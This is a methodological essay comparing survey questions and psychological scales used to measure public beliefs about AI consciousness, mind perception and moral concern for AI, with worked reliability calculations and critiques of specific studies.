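A person can find a chatbot lifelike without believing that it feels anything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked about this impression and this belief separately. They asked how conscious or sentient AI assistants seem "when you interact with them", and whether AI assistants are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense". Both questions used sliders from 0 to 100, as did four more specific questions about whether AI has emotions, is aware of its own existence, feels hurt by insults and feels pleased by thanks.

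Answers to the "actually conscious" question and the four specific ones correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.72. The "seem" question correlated with them at only 0.28 to 0.30, so it shared about 8% of its variance with each. Kirk and colleagues therefore averaged the other five into one measure of belief and analysed the "seem" question separately.

Random error can't plausibly explain so weak a correlation. Take 0.29 for the correlation and 0.64, the middle of the range for the other five, as the reliability of the "actually conscious" question. If both questions measured exactly the same thing, the reliability of the "seem" question would have to be

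0.29² / 0.64 ≈ 0.13

Noise would then account for 87% of the variation in answers to the question. A question that noisy would be poor at detecting any change, yet answers to this one changed strongly in response to the experiment that included it.

For that experiment, Kirk's team recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team altered the model's internal processing to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, and assigned the versions at random. By the end, users of the relationship-seeking versions rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious than users of the relationship-avoiding versions did. On the five questions about what AI really is, the difference was about 5 points.

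So a more personable chatbot changed the impression about twice as much as the belief, though the belief did change. In a parallel study, where people had only one session and answered the questions a month later, the difference in belief was less than 1 point and could easily have been chance. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits with the idea that repeated impressions gradually become beliefs.

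A poll that asks whether an AI has ever seemed conscious measures whether people have had that impression, even briefly. Kirk and colleagues cite global surveys in which a third of people said they had. Someone could answer yes because of one striking conversation, even if they dismissed the idea a minute later. The result is useful to a company deciding how its chatbot should talk, but it doesn't measure how many people believe AI is conscious.

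### What respondents mean by the words

These surveys use different definitions. AIMS defines sentience by positive and negative experiences. An AI that could see colours but feel neither pleasure nor pain would therefore not count as sentient in AIMS, though it would count as having subjective experience in Dreksler's survey. Her team warns that people may be more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. If so, AIMS should get fewer yes answers than a survey with a broader definition, even from the same respondents.

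Respondents may also use their own definitions of consciousness. Dreksler's team asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a human without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of AI researchers thought so for any of the tasks. Someone who holds the public's view may take a good AI novel as evidence of subjective experience, while the typical researcher would take it only as evidence of ability. If AI becomes more capable, more of the public could therefore say it is conscious without changing their view of what consciousness requires.

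Some evidence suggests that laypeople's answers are about feeling and not just intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues also had people rate ChatGPT on 20 specific mental states. The consciousness ratings were more strongly related to ratings of states such as happiness and fear than to ratings of abilities such as planning and reasoning. This suggests that the single question measures roughly what it is meant to measure. But the average rating was 12 for the feelings, 21.5 for consciousness and 59 for the abilities, so at least some people must call ChatGPT slightly conscious while denying that it feels the emotions on the list. They may be thinking of perception or awareness, or of something closer to intelligence.

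Providing a definition reduces this ambiguity, but the respondent is then answering the researchers' question and may no longer express the view she would give to a friend. In one survey, Pauketat and colleagues defined "sentience" but left "AGI" and "superintelligence" undefined to find out how people respond to those terms without guidance. A legislator who wants to know what voters mean when they call AI conscious needs the undefined version, with a follow-up question about what they had in mind. Researchers need the definition to compare countries or years.

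"Not sure" is equally hard to interpret. It can come from someone who has never thought about the question, or from a philosopher who has thought about it for decades and considers the evidence inconclusive. On a slider without a "not sure" option, the first may leave the marker near the middle and the second may choose 50 on purpose. Kirk's team asked respondents how confident they were in each of the two main answers, which can distinguish a considered 50 from a guess. Dreksler's team also asked about confidence, and found that both groups were only about 50% confident in their forecasts. AIMS could add a confidence question, which takes a few seconds to answer, without changing its yearly series.

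### When one question is enough

No one in these studies answered the same question about AI consciousness twice, so the studies don't show how stable a person's answer is. Colombatto and colleagues reused the earlier rating scale with new participants. Kirk's team followed its participants for a month but asked about consciousness only at the end. Dreksler and her co-authors surveyed people in a single session, and they list unstable answers among the survey's limitations because few people had thought about the subject before.

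The correlations in Kirk's study allow a rough estimate. If the five questions about what AI really is measured a single belief equally well, the correlation between any two of them would equal the reliability of each, so one question would have a reliability of about 0.64. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all five would have a reliability of

(5 × 0.64) / (1 + 4 × 0.64) ≈ 0.90

The estimate could be too high or too low. People answering five sliders in one questionnaire may repeat their answers, which would make each question look more reliable than it is. The questions also cover different things, such as being aware of one's own existence and being pleased by thanks, which would make each one look less reliable than it is.

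A single question with a reliability of 0.64 can still be good enough to test a particular claim. Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who think ChatGPT is conscious are more willing to follow its advice. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. Consciousness ratings correlated at −0.10 with taking the advice. Correcting for the question's reliability gives −0.10 / √0.64, or about −0.13. The relationship would still be weak and in the opposite direction from the one many people expect, so a longer scale would hardly have changed the conclusion.

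Randomised experiments can also rely on one question, since random error affects both groups alike. The "seem" question alone was enough to detect the 11-point difference in Kirk's study. However, about 2,000 people answered it, and a study with 100 people would need a more precise measure.

When most of the public denies that AI is conscious, a single slider question gives an average rating that is slightly too high. The classical model assumes that errors go up as often as down, but a person whose true rating is 1, the lowest on the scale, can only err upward. With 43% of the sample at the bottom, some of the errors won't cancel, however many people respond. A yes/no question avoids the slider problem, though careless answers also inflate a small yes share.

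A single question mainly misses the reason for the answer. Two people may both say that no AI is sentient, one because she thinks machines could never feel and the other because she thinks today's models are too simple. They will probably disagree about the next generation of AI. Dreksler's question about whether AI will ever have subjective experience distinguishes their views, and so would a set of questions about particular capacities.

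### Whether belief in AI consciousness is growing

AIMS allows a fair comparison of attitudes before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pauketat and colleagues report that belief in the sentience of current AIs was about the same in mid-2023 as in 2021. With 1,000 people in each survey and near 20% answering yes, the margin of error on the change is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small rise could have gone undetected.

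A yes/no/not sure question can also miss changes in opinion that don't change people's answers. Someone whose confidence in AI sentience had risen from 5% to 30% would still answer no or not sure. In the main 2023 survey, Sentience Institute found significant changes since 2021 in nine of 93 comparisons, including higher ratings of AIs' capacity to think analytically.

Ratings on Colombatto's scale moved in the other direction. The share of respondents who rated ChatGPT above 1 fell from 67% to 57% in 13 months, a 10-point drop with a margin of error of about 7 points. The advice task added in the later study probably didn't cause the fall, because people who did the task before rating ChatGPT gave it slightly higher ratings than people who rated it first. A more likely cause is that the team excluded 82 people who failed catch questions during the task. Careless respondents nearly always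 choose a rating above 1, and the first survey had no such task to screen them out.

The fall is still some evidence against the idea that people will steadily come to believe AI is conscious as they become familiar with it. Live Science reported that in the first survey, the more often people used chatbots, the higher the ratings they gave. This could be because using a chatbot changes beliefs, or because people who already find chatbots lifelike use them more. Kirk's experiment supports the first explanation, but only for chatbots that behave like friends.

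In Poland, 74% of respondents answered above the lowest point of this scale, so that share is high outside the United States too. The 17-point gap between this result and the 2024 US survey doesn't establish that belief has risen again since then, because it could reflect the different country or the different kind of panel.

New polls can extend these series only if they match the method as well as the topic. To follow on from AIMS, a poll has to ask about any existing AI, show the same definition and offer "not sure". Without that option, the roughly 38% who were unsure in 2023 would have to choose a side, and the yes share could be anywhere from 20% to 58% with no change in opinion. A poll that asks only about ChatGPT would start from a yes share of about 10%, not 20%. Recruitment also has to match, because Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey 2024* found that people from the survey site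 Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI than those from Ipsos, even after adjustment for demographics.

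## How the scales for mind perception compare

Someone who rates ChatGPT as slightly conscious may be thinking of feelings, awareness or intelligence. To find out which, psychologists ask about many separate capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and combine the answers into scales. Five of the main scales date from 2006 to 2019, before ChatGPT came out. Their creators disagree about whether people judge minds on two dimensions, three, or more.

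### Experience and agency

The most influential study of mind perception is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to the team's website compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet that responded to people with facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered either one of 18 capacities, such as feeling fear or telling right from wrong, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Respondents judged all 78 possible pairs of characters, and the team analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

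Researchers look for dimensions in such data using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear and pain, the analyst assumes that one hidden variable, called a factor, influences all three scores. Gray's team used a similar method, principal components analysis, and found two dimensions. They named one "experience" (hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others) and the other "agency" (self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others).

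A loading is the correlation between a question and a dimension. In Gray and colleagues' results, hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control had 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. But consciousness, which they defined as having experiences and being aware of things, had 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Researchers therefore can't treat either score as a measure of whether people think AI is conscious.

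The paper reports that experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, but those percentages seem to describe the two components before rotation, a step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each question loads mainly on one of them. Before rotation, the component with 88% is a general dimension that runs from less mind to more. After rotation, experience and agency each account for about 48% of the variance, because their squared published loadings add up to 8.7 and 8.6 out of a total of 18, one for each question.

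Pairwise comparisons also show only where a character stands relative to the others. If people place a robot below a frog on pain, they may think the robot feels a little or nothing at all. So the original method can't estimate how many people believe AI has feelings, and later researchers who study the same mental capacities usually ask for ordinary ratings instead.

### Four other instruments

A year earlier, Megan Kozak, Abigail Marsh and Daniel Wegner published the Mind Attribution Scale, a set of ten questions for judging other people. It has three dimensions: emotion (for example, feeling pain and pleasure), intention (planning, doing things on purpose) and cognition, which groups being conscious with memory and thought.

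In their first study, Kozak's team found that people who attributed more mind to someone also tended to describe that person's actions by their purpose rather than their mechanics. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports a correlation of 0.30 in the original study and 0.08 in Hin and Feldman's 2021 replication. The original 90% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.53 and the new one from −0.07 to 0.24. The intervals overlap so much that the replication doesn't refute the original result, but it leaves the correlation with little support as evidence that the scale is valid.

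The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) instead measures how readily a person sees minds in non-human things generally. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) report in *Who Sees Human?* that scores predict how much moral care, responsibility and trust people give to an agent. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists the 15 questions. Five are about animals, such as whether cows have intentions. The other ten include whether "the average robot" has consciousness and whether the wind has intentions.

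Only two of the IDAQ's 15 questions are mainly about robots or computers, and three more ask about technology in general, televisions and cars. A person who gave the highest rating to the robot and the computer and the lowest to everything else would score 13% of the way from the minimum total to the maximum. The IDAQ is therefore a poor measure of belief in AI minds, although it can help explain why some people hold that belief and others don't. The HRI Scale Database gives it 9 of 13 possible points for its development and documentation. Its creators reported tests of reliability and validity, but not the full list of questions they started with or each question's factor loading.

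Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, had people rate 40 capacities from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In their first study, 405 US adults recruited online each rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do. The capacities fell into three groups, which the team called body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices). The same groups appeared in a repeat of the study with 406 people, in a study where each person rated the beetle and the robot together, and in one where 431 people each rated one of 21 targets, from a stapler and a computer to an adult.

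These groups cut across the distinction between experience and agency. Respondents thought robots quite capable of sensing temperature and seeing, which are kinds of experience, but not of free will or telling right from wrong, which are kinds of agency. Averaging the items into two scores could give an AI with cameras but no feelings a middling score for experience. In the first study, "being conscious" loaded 0.71 on the body factor, 0.36 on heart and 0.12 on mind, so respondents grouped it with hunger and pain. People who think of consciousness this way may refuse to call an AI conscious because it has no body, however well it reasons.

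Malle's *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019) presents the newest of the five instruments, which was also built with robots in mind. Malle collected ratings from five samples, about 1,200 people in total, and reduced a pool of questions to 20. His three dimensions are affect (feeling pain, being happy), moral and social cognition (upholding values, understanding what others think) and what he calls reality interaction (perceiving, learning, communicating). Separating negative from positive affect, and moral from social cognition, gives five subscales of four questions each. He left consciousness out of his first set of questions because it was too abstract and had fitted neither of the two older dimensions.

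The names of the dimensions don't describe their contents well. Malle points out that almost half of the questions most strongly associated with Weisman's "body" factor are about basic emotions. Her "mind" factor covers perception and memory but no feelings, whereas other researchers use "mind perception" for an average that also includes feelings.

### Why the number of dimensions changes

Weisman and colleagues concluded that the studies disagreed mainly because of the way people gave their answers. The questions could also matter, since Gray's list had none on seeing or hearing and so couldn't have produced a factor for perception. But when Weisman's team asked 549 people to compare Gray's 13 characters on the 40 capacities from its own list, it still found two dimensions, close to agency and experience. The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, since Kozak's team had found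 three dimensions with only ten questions.

Each of Gray's surveys covered one capacity, so researchers could compare the characters' average ratings but couldn't check whether the people who granted a robot joy also granted it pain. If the characters with high average ratings for joy also had high ones for pain, the two capacities would fall into one dimension. Weisman's respondents each rated one or two targets on all 40 capacities, and the analysis used their individual answers.

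A formula shows how much this matters. Let v₁ and v₂ be the shares of the variance in two sets of ratings that come from differences between targets. Let r_b be the correlation between the targets' averages, and r_w the correlation among people rating the same target. The correlation in the pooled individual ratings is then

r = r_b × √(v₁v₂) + r_w × √((1 − v₁)(1 − v₂))

Suppose that differences between targets account for 80% of the variance in ratings of both joy and pain, and that each target's average rating is the same for both. Suppose also that people who rate a particular robot higher on joy are no more likely than others to rate it higher on pain. An analyst could then correctly report a correlation of 1 between the average ratings, 0.8 across the pooled ratings, or 0 among people rating the same robot.

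The choice of targets also affects the result, because pooled ratings still contain the differences between targets. In the studies that used only a beetle and a robot, "doing computations" had a loading of about −0.75 on the body factor because one target gets hungry and the other computes, not because respondents thought the two capacities conflict. The set of 21 targets included adults and children, who can both compute and feel guilty. With that set, the loading on body weakened to −0.40, and "doing computations" loaded most strongly on heart (0.51), alongside guilt and pride.

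Judgments about children produce another structure. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* reports that when US adults judged infants and children of different ages, they separated social connection, such as love and humour, from negative affect, such as distress and frustration. These two factors had no obvious counterpart in earlier studies of mind perception, though a broad split between bodily sensation and cognition appeared again. Judgments about chatbots might similarly reveal distinctions that don't appear in judgments about beetles, such as between showing sympathy and feeling it.

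The results also depend on what people are asked about the target. When Malle asked which capacities people, children and robots have, three dimensions fitted the answers well. When he asked which capacities people would like a robot to have, three dimensions were enough for two samples, but a third needed five. In all three samples, negative emotions separated from positive ones. People may want a cheerful home robot but not an angry one, even if they would expect a being that can feel one emotion to be able to feel the other.

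Finally, the analyst has to decide how many dimensions to keep. A common rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single question. This rule keeps too many components when there are many questions. Malle preferred parallel analysis, in which a computer repeatedly shuffles the answers to remove any real relationships, and the analyst keeps only components larger than those that appear by chance. In one of his samples, older rules gave between 6 and 13 dimensions, while parallel analysis gave 3 or 4. In the one sample on desired capacities where he settled on five dimensions, parallel analysis had given three, but he couldn't interpret them.

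Gray's two dimensions and Weisman's three can both be right, as Weisman and colleagues suggest. Gray's describe how people rank different beings, and Weisman's describe which capacities people think go together. In most surveys on AI, researchers ask about a single kind of target and want to explain why respondents disagree about it. For that purpose, analyses of individual answers are more relevant than analyses of averages.

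### Whether mind, autonomy and sentience are separate

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested three six-question scales on an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. One covered sentience (such as feeling pain or perceiving with senses), one covered autonomy (such as deciding its own goals), and one, from earlier research, covered mind in general (such as having feelings and thinking analytically). Respondents answered using sliders from 0 to 100. In four experiments, a total of 2,702 US adults first read descriptions of Corion that varied in how autonomous or sentient it was.

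Ratings of mind and sentience correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 in the four experiments. Correlations among all three measures (mind, sentience and autonomy) ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, so the low values all came from pairs that included autonomy. At first sight, this suggests that mind and sentience are nearly the same construct and that autonomy is a different one.

Some of the 0.89 comes from the experiment itself. It appeared in the second study, in which half of the respondents read that Corion had rich sensations and moods and the other half read that it had none. The description raised or lowered both ratings together. From the reported size of these differences, the description accounted for about 68% of the variance in sentience ratings and 53% of the variance in mind ratings. With only two groups, r_b is 1, and the earlier formula gives

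0.89 = √(0.68 × 0.53) + r_w × √(0.32 × 0.47)

r_w ≈ (0.89 − 0.60) / 0.39 ≈ 0.74

Among people who read the same description, then, the correlation between the two scales was probably about 0.74. The same method gives 0.77 for the first experiment, which described Corion's autonomy but didn't say whether it was sentient. If random error was the same size in both groups, correcting for it raises the 0.74 to about 0.84, which means the two scales shared about 70% of their true variance. That overlap is large, but a researcher who used one scale in place of the other would miss the remaining 30% or so.

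The overlap is also partly due to the mind scale's items, which ask about feelings as well as thought. It makes more sense to treat "mind" as a mixture of autonomy and sentience than as a third construct. The experiments support that reading. In the third, which varied both traits, each description strongly affected ratings of its own trait and only slightly affected ratings of the other. Both descriptions clearly raised ratings of mind, but the description of sentience raised them much more. An exploratory factor analysis by Pauketat and colleagues also separated sentience from autonomy and found three dimensions in all.

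Ordinary respondents distinguish autonomy from sentience less clearly than the researchers do. In pilot studies, people associated autonomy with free will, self-control and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mainly with feelings, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. Without a definition, someone who calls an AI "sentient" may partly mean that it acts on its own. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience had a correlation of 0.78. The text had told people only about Corion's sentience, so they apparently inferred its autonomy.

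### Consistent answers and valid ones

Researchers usually support a scale by reporting its internal consistency, the degree to which people who score high on one question also score high on the others. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. In the Corion experiments, alpha was 0.86 to 0.91 for mind, 0.93 to 0.98 for autonomy and 0.95 to 0.99 for sentience. By textbook standards, all of these values are good or excellent.

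But alpha depends on what respondents have just read as well as on the questions. If n questions have a given alpha, the Spearman–Brown formula run backwards gives the average correlation between any two of them:

average correlation = alpha / (n − (n − 1) × alpha)

In the first experiment, participants had read nothing about whether Corion could feel, and the six sentience questions had an alpha of 0.95. The average correlation between them was therefore 0.95 / (6 − 5 × 0.95), or 0.76. In the second experiment, participants read a description of Corion's capacity to feel, and alpha rose to 0.99, which implies an average correlation of about 0.94. Alpha rose because of the descriptions, not because the questions had improved. People who had just read that Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods rated it high on all six questions, and people who had read the opposite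 rated it low on all six. Alpha for the autonomy scale also rose, from 0.93 when the text didn't describe Corion's autonomy to 0.98 when it did.

Internal consistency has been high for a real AI companion too. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people in places such as shopping venues, fairs and a museum to talk for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a persona on the companion app Replika. Participants answered questions based on Gray's two dimensions, about AI in general before the conversation and about Jackie afterwards. The researchers reported omega, which is similar to alpha but doesn't assume that every question reflects the construct equally well.

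| Rating by Banks and Li's participants | Omega | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general, agentic mind | 0.81 | 4.24 |
| AI in general, experiential mind | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| Jackie, agentic mind | 0.90 | 3.92 |
| Jackie, experiential mind | 0.93 | 2.29 |

These reliabilities are rough estimates because they come from 46 people. Even accurate estimates wouldn't show that the scales measure beliefs about minds. Ten questions about how polite a chatbot is would also have a high omega, but their total would measure perceived politeness even if it were called "experiential mind".

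The low average of 2.3 means that most participants disagreed with most of the statements about feelings. A more realistic worry is that some people may habitually choose "strongly disagree" and others "disagree", whatever the subject. The first group would then score consistently lower on experiential mind without being any more certain that Jackie feels nothing, and omega would still be high.

Agreement on high ratings can also be ambiguous. Gray's agency dimension includes memory and communication, and a companion app stores information and produces sentences. One respondent may agree that Jackie remembers because the app keeps a record, and another because he imagines someone recalling an earlier chat. Their answers would be equally consistent. To tell them apart, researchers could ask people to explain their answers, or include statements that only the second respondent would agree with,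 such as that Jackie thinks about past conversations when nobody is using the app.

Low consistency isn't always a fault, either. For their first two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues measured people's general tendency to anthropomorphise with eight questions, including the IDAQ's question about whether a tree has a mind of its own. Alpha was 0.72 and 0.74. The lower figure implies an average correlation of 0.24 between pairs of questions, which is what one would expect if people can believe that computers have minds but trees don't. Dropping the questions about natural objects might raise alpha, but the scale would then cover less of the general tendency to anthropomorphise.

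### Comparing AI with humans and animals

Surveys often compare how much mind people see in chatbots, animals and humans. These comparisons require measurement invariance, which researchers usually test in stages. They first check that the same questions form the same factors for each target, then that the loadings, which show how strongly each question is related to its factor, are equal. Finally, they check that people who see the same amount of the underlying capacity in two targets would give both targets the same rating on each question. Unless the scale passes this last check, a difference between averages may come from the questions rather than from how much mind people see.

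Suppose four questions measure agency on a scale from 1 to 7, and one of them is about memory. If people give chatbots 2 extra points on that question because computers store data, the average for chatbots will be 2 / 4 = 0.5 points too high. A study might then report that people see more agency in chatbots than in dogs, even though they see the same amount in both.

The main scales don't come with evidence that the same structure fits humans, animals and robots separately. Gray, Weisman and Malle each built their dimensions by analysing several targets together, which shows only which structure fits the whole set. A scale can therefore include an AI among its targets without having passed any test of whether it works for AI.

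The closest thing to such a test is Weisman and colleagues' separate analyses of the beetle and the robot. They planned these in advance but later demoted them as flawed, because an analysis of one target finds only the capacities that people disagree about for that target. If everyone agrees that robots don't get hungry, hunger can't help to form a factor. The results were still broadly consistent with those of the main analyses. The most reliable finding was that people distinguished emotions from perception for both targets. This is encouraging for a survey that measures the two separately, but it is much weaker than full invariance.

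Their objection applies even more strongly to chatbots. People can disagree about whether a chatbot has emotions, but few will disagree about whether it gets hungry, so researchers will learn almost nothing about AI from some questions that work well for animals. Malle dropped the questions on hunger and physiology from one of his robot studies for this reason. The shorter scale suits robots better, but it lacks some of the clearest markers of experience in the older framework, and its scores are no longer comparable with scores for animals on the long version.

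Comparing groups of respondents raises the same problem. Gray and colleagues reported that Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. They calculated both groups' scores with weights from the whole sample, which assumes that Republicans and Democrats understand the capacities, and group them, in the same way. The result was one of 23 statistically significant differences among 234 comparisons, and about 12 would be expected by chance alone. It suggests a partisan difference but does not establish one, and it would be worth testing with a modern AI.

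### Ratings and behaviour

If a scale measures what people believe, its scores should predict at least some of what they do. Banks and Li review mixed evidence on this. In some studies, people treated machines socially or predicted their behaviour as if they had minds, but denied that the machines had minds. One line of work found that indirect signs of mind perception matched explicit answers only for emotions. Either people hold beliefs that they won't admit to, or they follow social habits with machines without believing anything about their minds. A questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, and neither can behaviour alone.

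Studies that seem to show strong effects often compare one set of ratings with another. Across Gray's 13 characters, agency ratings correlated at 0.82 with judgments that a character deserved punishment for causing a death, and experience ratings correlated at 0.85 with reluctance to harm the character. The choices were hypothetical. With only 13 characters, the first correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. In Banks and Li's study, ratings of how good a companion Jackie would be shared 55% of their variance with earlier ratings of AI's capacity for experience. The same people gave both ratings on the same seven-point scale, so a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing could account for part of the link.

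Comparing ratings with behaviour is a stricter test. In the studies on consciousness, the only direct comparison of this kind with a chatbot found almost no relationship between people's ratings and their willingness to follow its advice. That doesn't make the ratings invalid, because people can take advice from something they don't think is conscious, such as a calculator. A better test would use behaviour that should depend on believing the AI is conscious, such as giving up part of a payment to spare it an experience described as painful. Researchers would also have to check that participants weren't giving up the money only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to.

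### Choosing a scale

The table sets the five instruments beside the two newer measures from the Corion experiments.

| Instrument | Questions, with an example | Dimensions | Evidence on quality | Machines rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Attribution Scale (2006) | 10; doing things on purpose | Emotion, intention, cognition | A correlation offered in its support fell from 0.30 to 0.08 in a replication | None; made for judging people |
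| Experience and agency (2007) | 18; feeling hungry | Experience, agency | A second team found the same two dimensions by the same method | Kismet |
| IDAQ (2010) | 15; whether the average computer has a mind of its own | Animals, non-animals | Meets 9 of 13 criteria for development and documentation | Robots, computers and other technology |
| Body, heart and mind (2017) | 40; feeling embarrassed | Body, heart, mind | Same three factors in four studies | Robot, computer |
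| Malle's scale (2019) | 20; upholding values | Three, which can be split into five | Three dimensions recur in most samples; each subscale is internally consistent | Several kinds of robot |
| Sentience and autonomy (2026) | 6 each; feeling pain, deciding one's own goals | Two | Alpha of 0.93 to 0.99, raised by the descriptions people read | An imaginary AI assistant |

Malle's 20 questions are the best starting point for a detailed picture of what people think AI can do and feel. They take half as long as Weisman's 40, separate emotion from perception, and have been through several rounds of testing on robots. Researchers should still run a new factor analysis on ratings of chatbots before they report subscale scores. They should also add a direct question about consciousness, since the scale's total score doesn't measure whether people think AI is conscious.

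Gray's two dimensions suit studies that rank AI among animals, people and other beings, but the ranking doesn't measure how much experience the public attributes to AI. The IDAQ is useful as a background variable in studies of why individuals differ. Experiments on how an AI's design affects people need the separate measures of sentience and autonomy, because an average for "mind" would hide which of the two had changed.

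A yearly poll rarely has room for 20 questions. It can include one or two of them for each kind of capacity, keep their wording fixed, and publish the result for each question separately. Averaging the results could make a rise in perceived intelligence look like a rise in perceived feeling, and perceived intelligence is more likely to rise as AI systems improve.

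## How the scales for inclusion in the moral circle compare

Researchers measure moral concern for AIs separately from beliefs about AI minds, because a person can believe that an AI feels nothing and still think it wrong to mistreat it, or believe that it suffers and not care. Many use the philosopher Peter Singer's image of a moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose welfare a person thinks deserves moral concern. Researchers have asked people to sort beings into rings, divide a fixed amount of concern among them, click on a diagram, respond to statements, and choose which of two AIs it would be worse to harm.

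### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) designed the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) to measure how much people care as well as whom they care about. Respondents place each of 30 entities in one of four zones. Earlier researchers had asked respondents only to circle the entities they included or cross out the ones they didn't.

| Zone | What placing an entity there means | Points |
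|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, with a personal obligation to ensure its welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | No concern, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical" | 0 |

The 30 entities come from ten groups of three: family and friends, the respondent's own community, outsiders, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, more sentient animals, less sentient animals, plants, and natural places. The points add up to a total between 0 and 90. Someone who puts 9 entities in the inner circle, 10 in the outer circle, 6 on the fringes and 5 outside scores 27 + 20 + 6 + 0 = 53.

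In the first study, 117 US adults averaged 44 points in total. Out of a maximum of 9 points per group, family and friends averaged 8.9, outsiders 4.5, the more sentient animals (chimpanzees, dolphins and cows) 3.9, plants 2.5 and villains 1.1.

The scale's Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, and *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* reports the same value for 341 psychology students. But with 30 entities, an alpha of 0.92 implies that ratings of any two entities correlate at only 0.28 on average. People who were more concerned about outsiders tended to be only slightly more concerned about forests and coral reefs (a correlation of 0.15). Two people with the same total score may therefore care about very different things.

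The average MES total is also less stable than the alpha suggests, so a single average is a poor estimate of how much a population cares. In the second study, 119 people recruited on the same website and given the same instructions averaged 54, ten points more than people in the first study. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it.

To save time, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten entities, one from each group. In their pilot study, alpha was 0.94 for the full scale and 0.84 for the short one. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the same drop for a scale a third as long:

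(0.94 / 3) / (1 − (2/3) × 0.94) ≈ 0.84

They also gave the short form to 307 people twice, five weeks apart. The two scores correlated at 0.61, well below 0.84, so something besides noise within one sitting must have changed people's answers. Crimston and colleagues suggest that moral concern depends partly on context, and *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* presents awe as one influence. This retest correlation is adequate for comparing large groups, but a rise in one person's score over five weeks is weak evidence that their moral circle has grown.

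### Whether the scores predict sacrifice

The MES describes concern as an obligation, so people with high scores should be more willing to make sacrifices for others. In the 2016 studies, total scores correlated with three hypothetical choices: putting animals and the environment ahead of national interests (0.44), donating an inheritance to such causes (0.35), and giving a kidney to various strangers (0.25).

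In another scenario, a dictator threatens to wipe out groups ranging from the respondent's home town to the world's ants, unless someone volunteers to die in their place. MES totals correlated at 0.25 with willingness to volunteer. The scale's instructions mentioned sacrifice, which might have produced the correlation. Crimston and colleagues removed the word from later studies and still found correlations of 0.27 and 0.23, so the relationship, though weak, doesn't seem to depend on the shared word. In the study that included the most other measures, the MES explained an additional 2% of the variance in willingness to die after accounting for 17 other variables, such as empathy and religiosity.

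One study measured behaviour by giving Australian students the chance to stay behind, unpaid, and write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee called Tommy. Each extra MES point was associated with an estimated 6% increase in the odds of doing so, so a student one standard deviation (about 11.6 points) above another had roughly twice the odds (1.06^11.6 ≈ 2). With only 89 students, though, the confidence interval ran from no effect to an 11% increase per point. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* provides further support, reporting higher moral expansiveness in two groups of altruists than in ordinary controls.

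None of this evidence involves AI. A campaign about chimpanzees is a fair test of the scale, which includes chimpanzees but no chatbots or robots.

### Adding AI to the list

Researchers can easily add "a chatbot" as a 31st entity, but the total will still provide almost no information about concern for AI. Moving the chatbot from outside the boundary to the inner circle adds 3 points out of a possible 93, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A person could score 90 with no concern for AI. Researchers therefore have to report the chatbot's placement separately, as a single-item measure.

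Crimston and colleagues had a related difficulty with rocks and other objects, a category they included in their first list but later dropped. Most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects, and alpha for the category was only 0.54. If it had three entities like the other categories, the average correlation between them was about 0.28, compared with 0.69 for the three plants. Respondents who think of AI as a kind of object may find its moral standing just as hard to judge, and their answers may be equally inconsistent.

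The label on the outermost zone also leaves no accurate option for someone who thinks today's chatbots deserve no concern but doesn't find such concern nonsensical. If she chooses "fringes" to avoid calling other people's concern nonsensical, she will appear to grant chatbots some moral standing.

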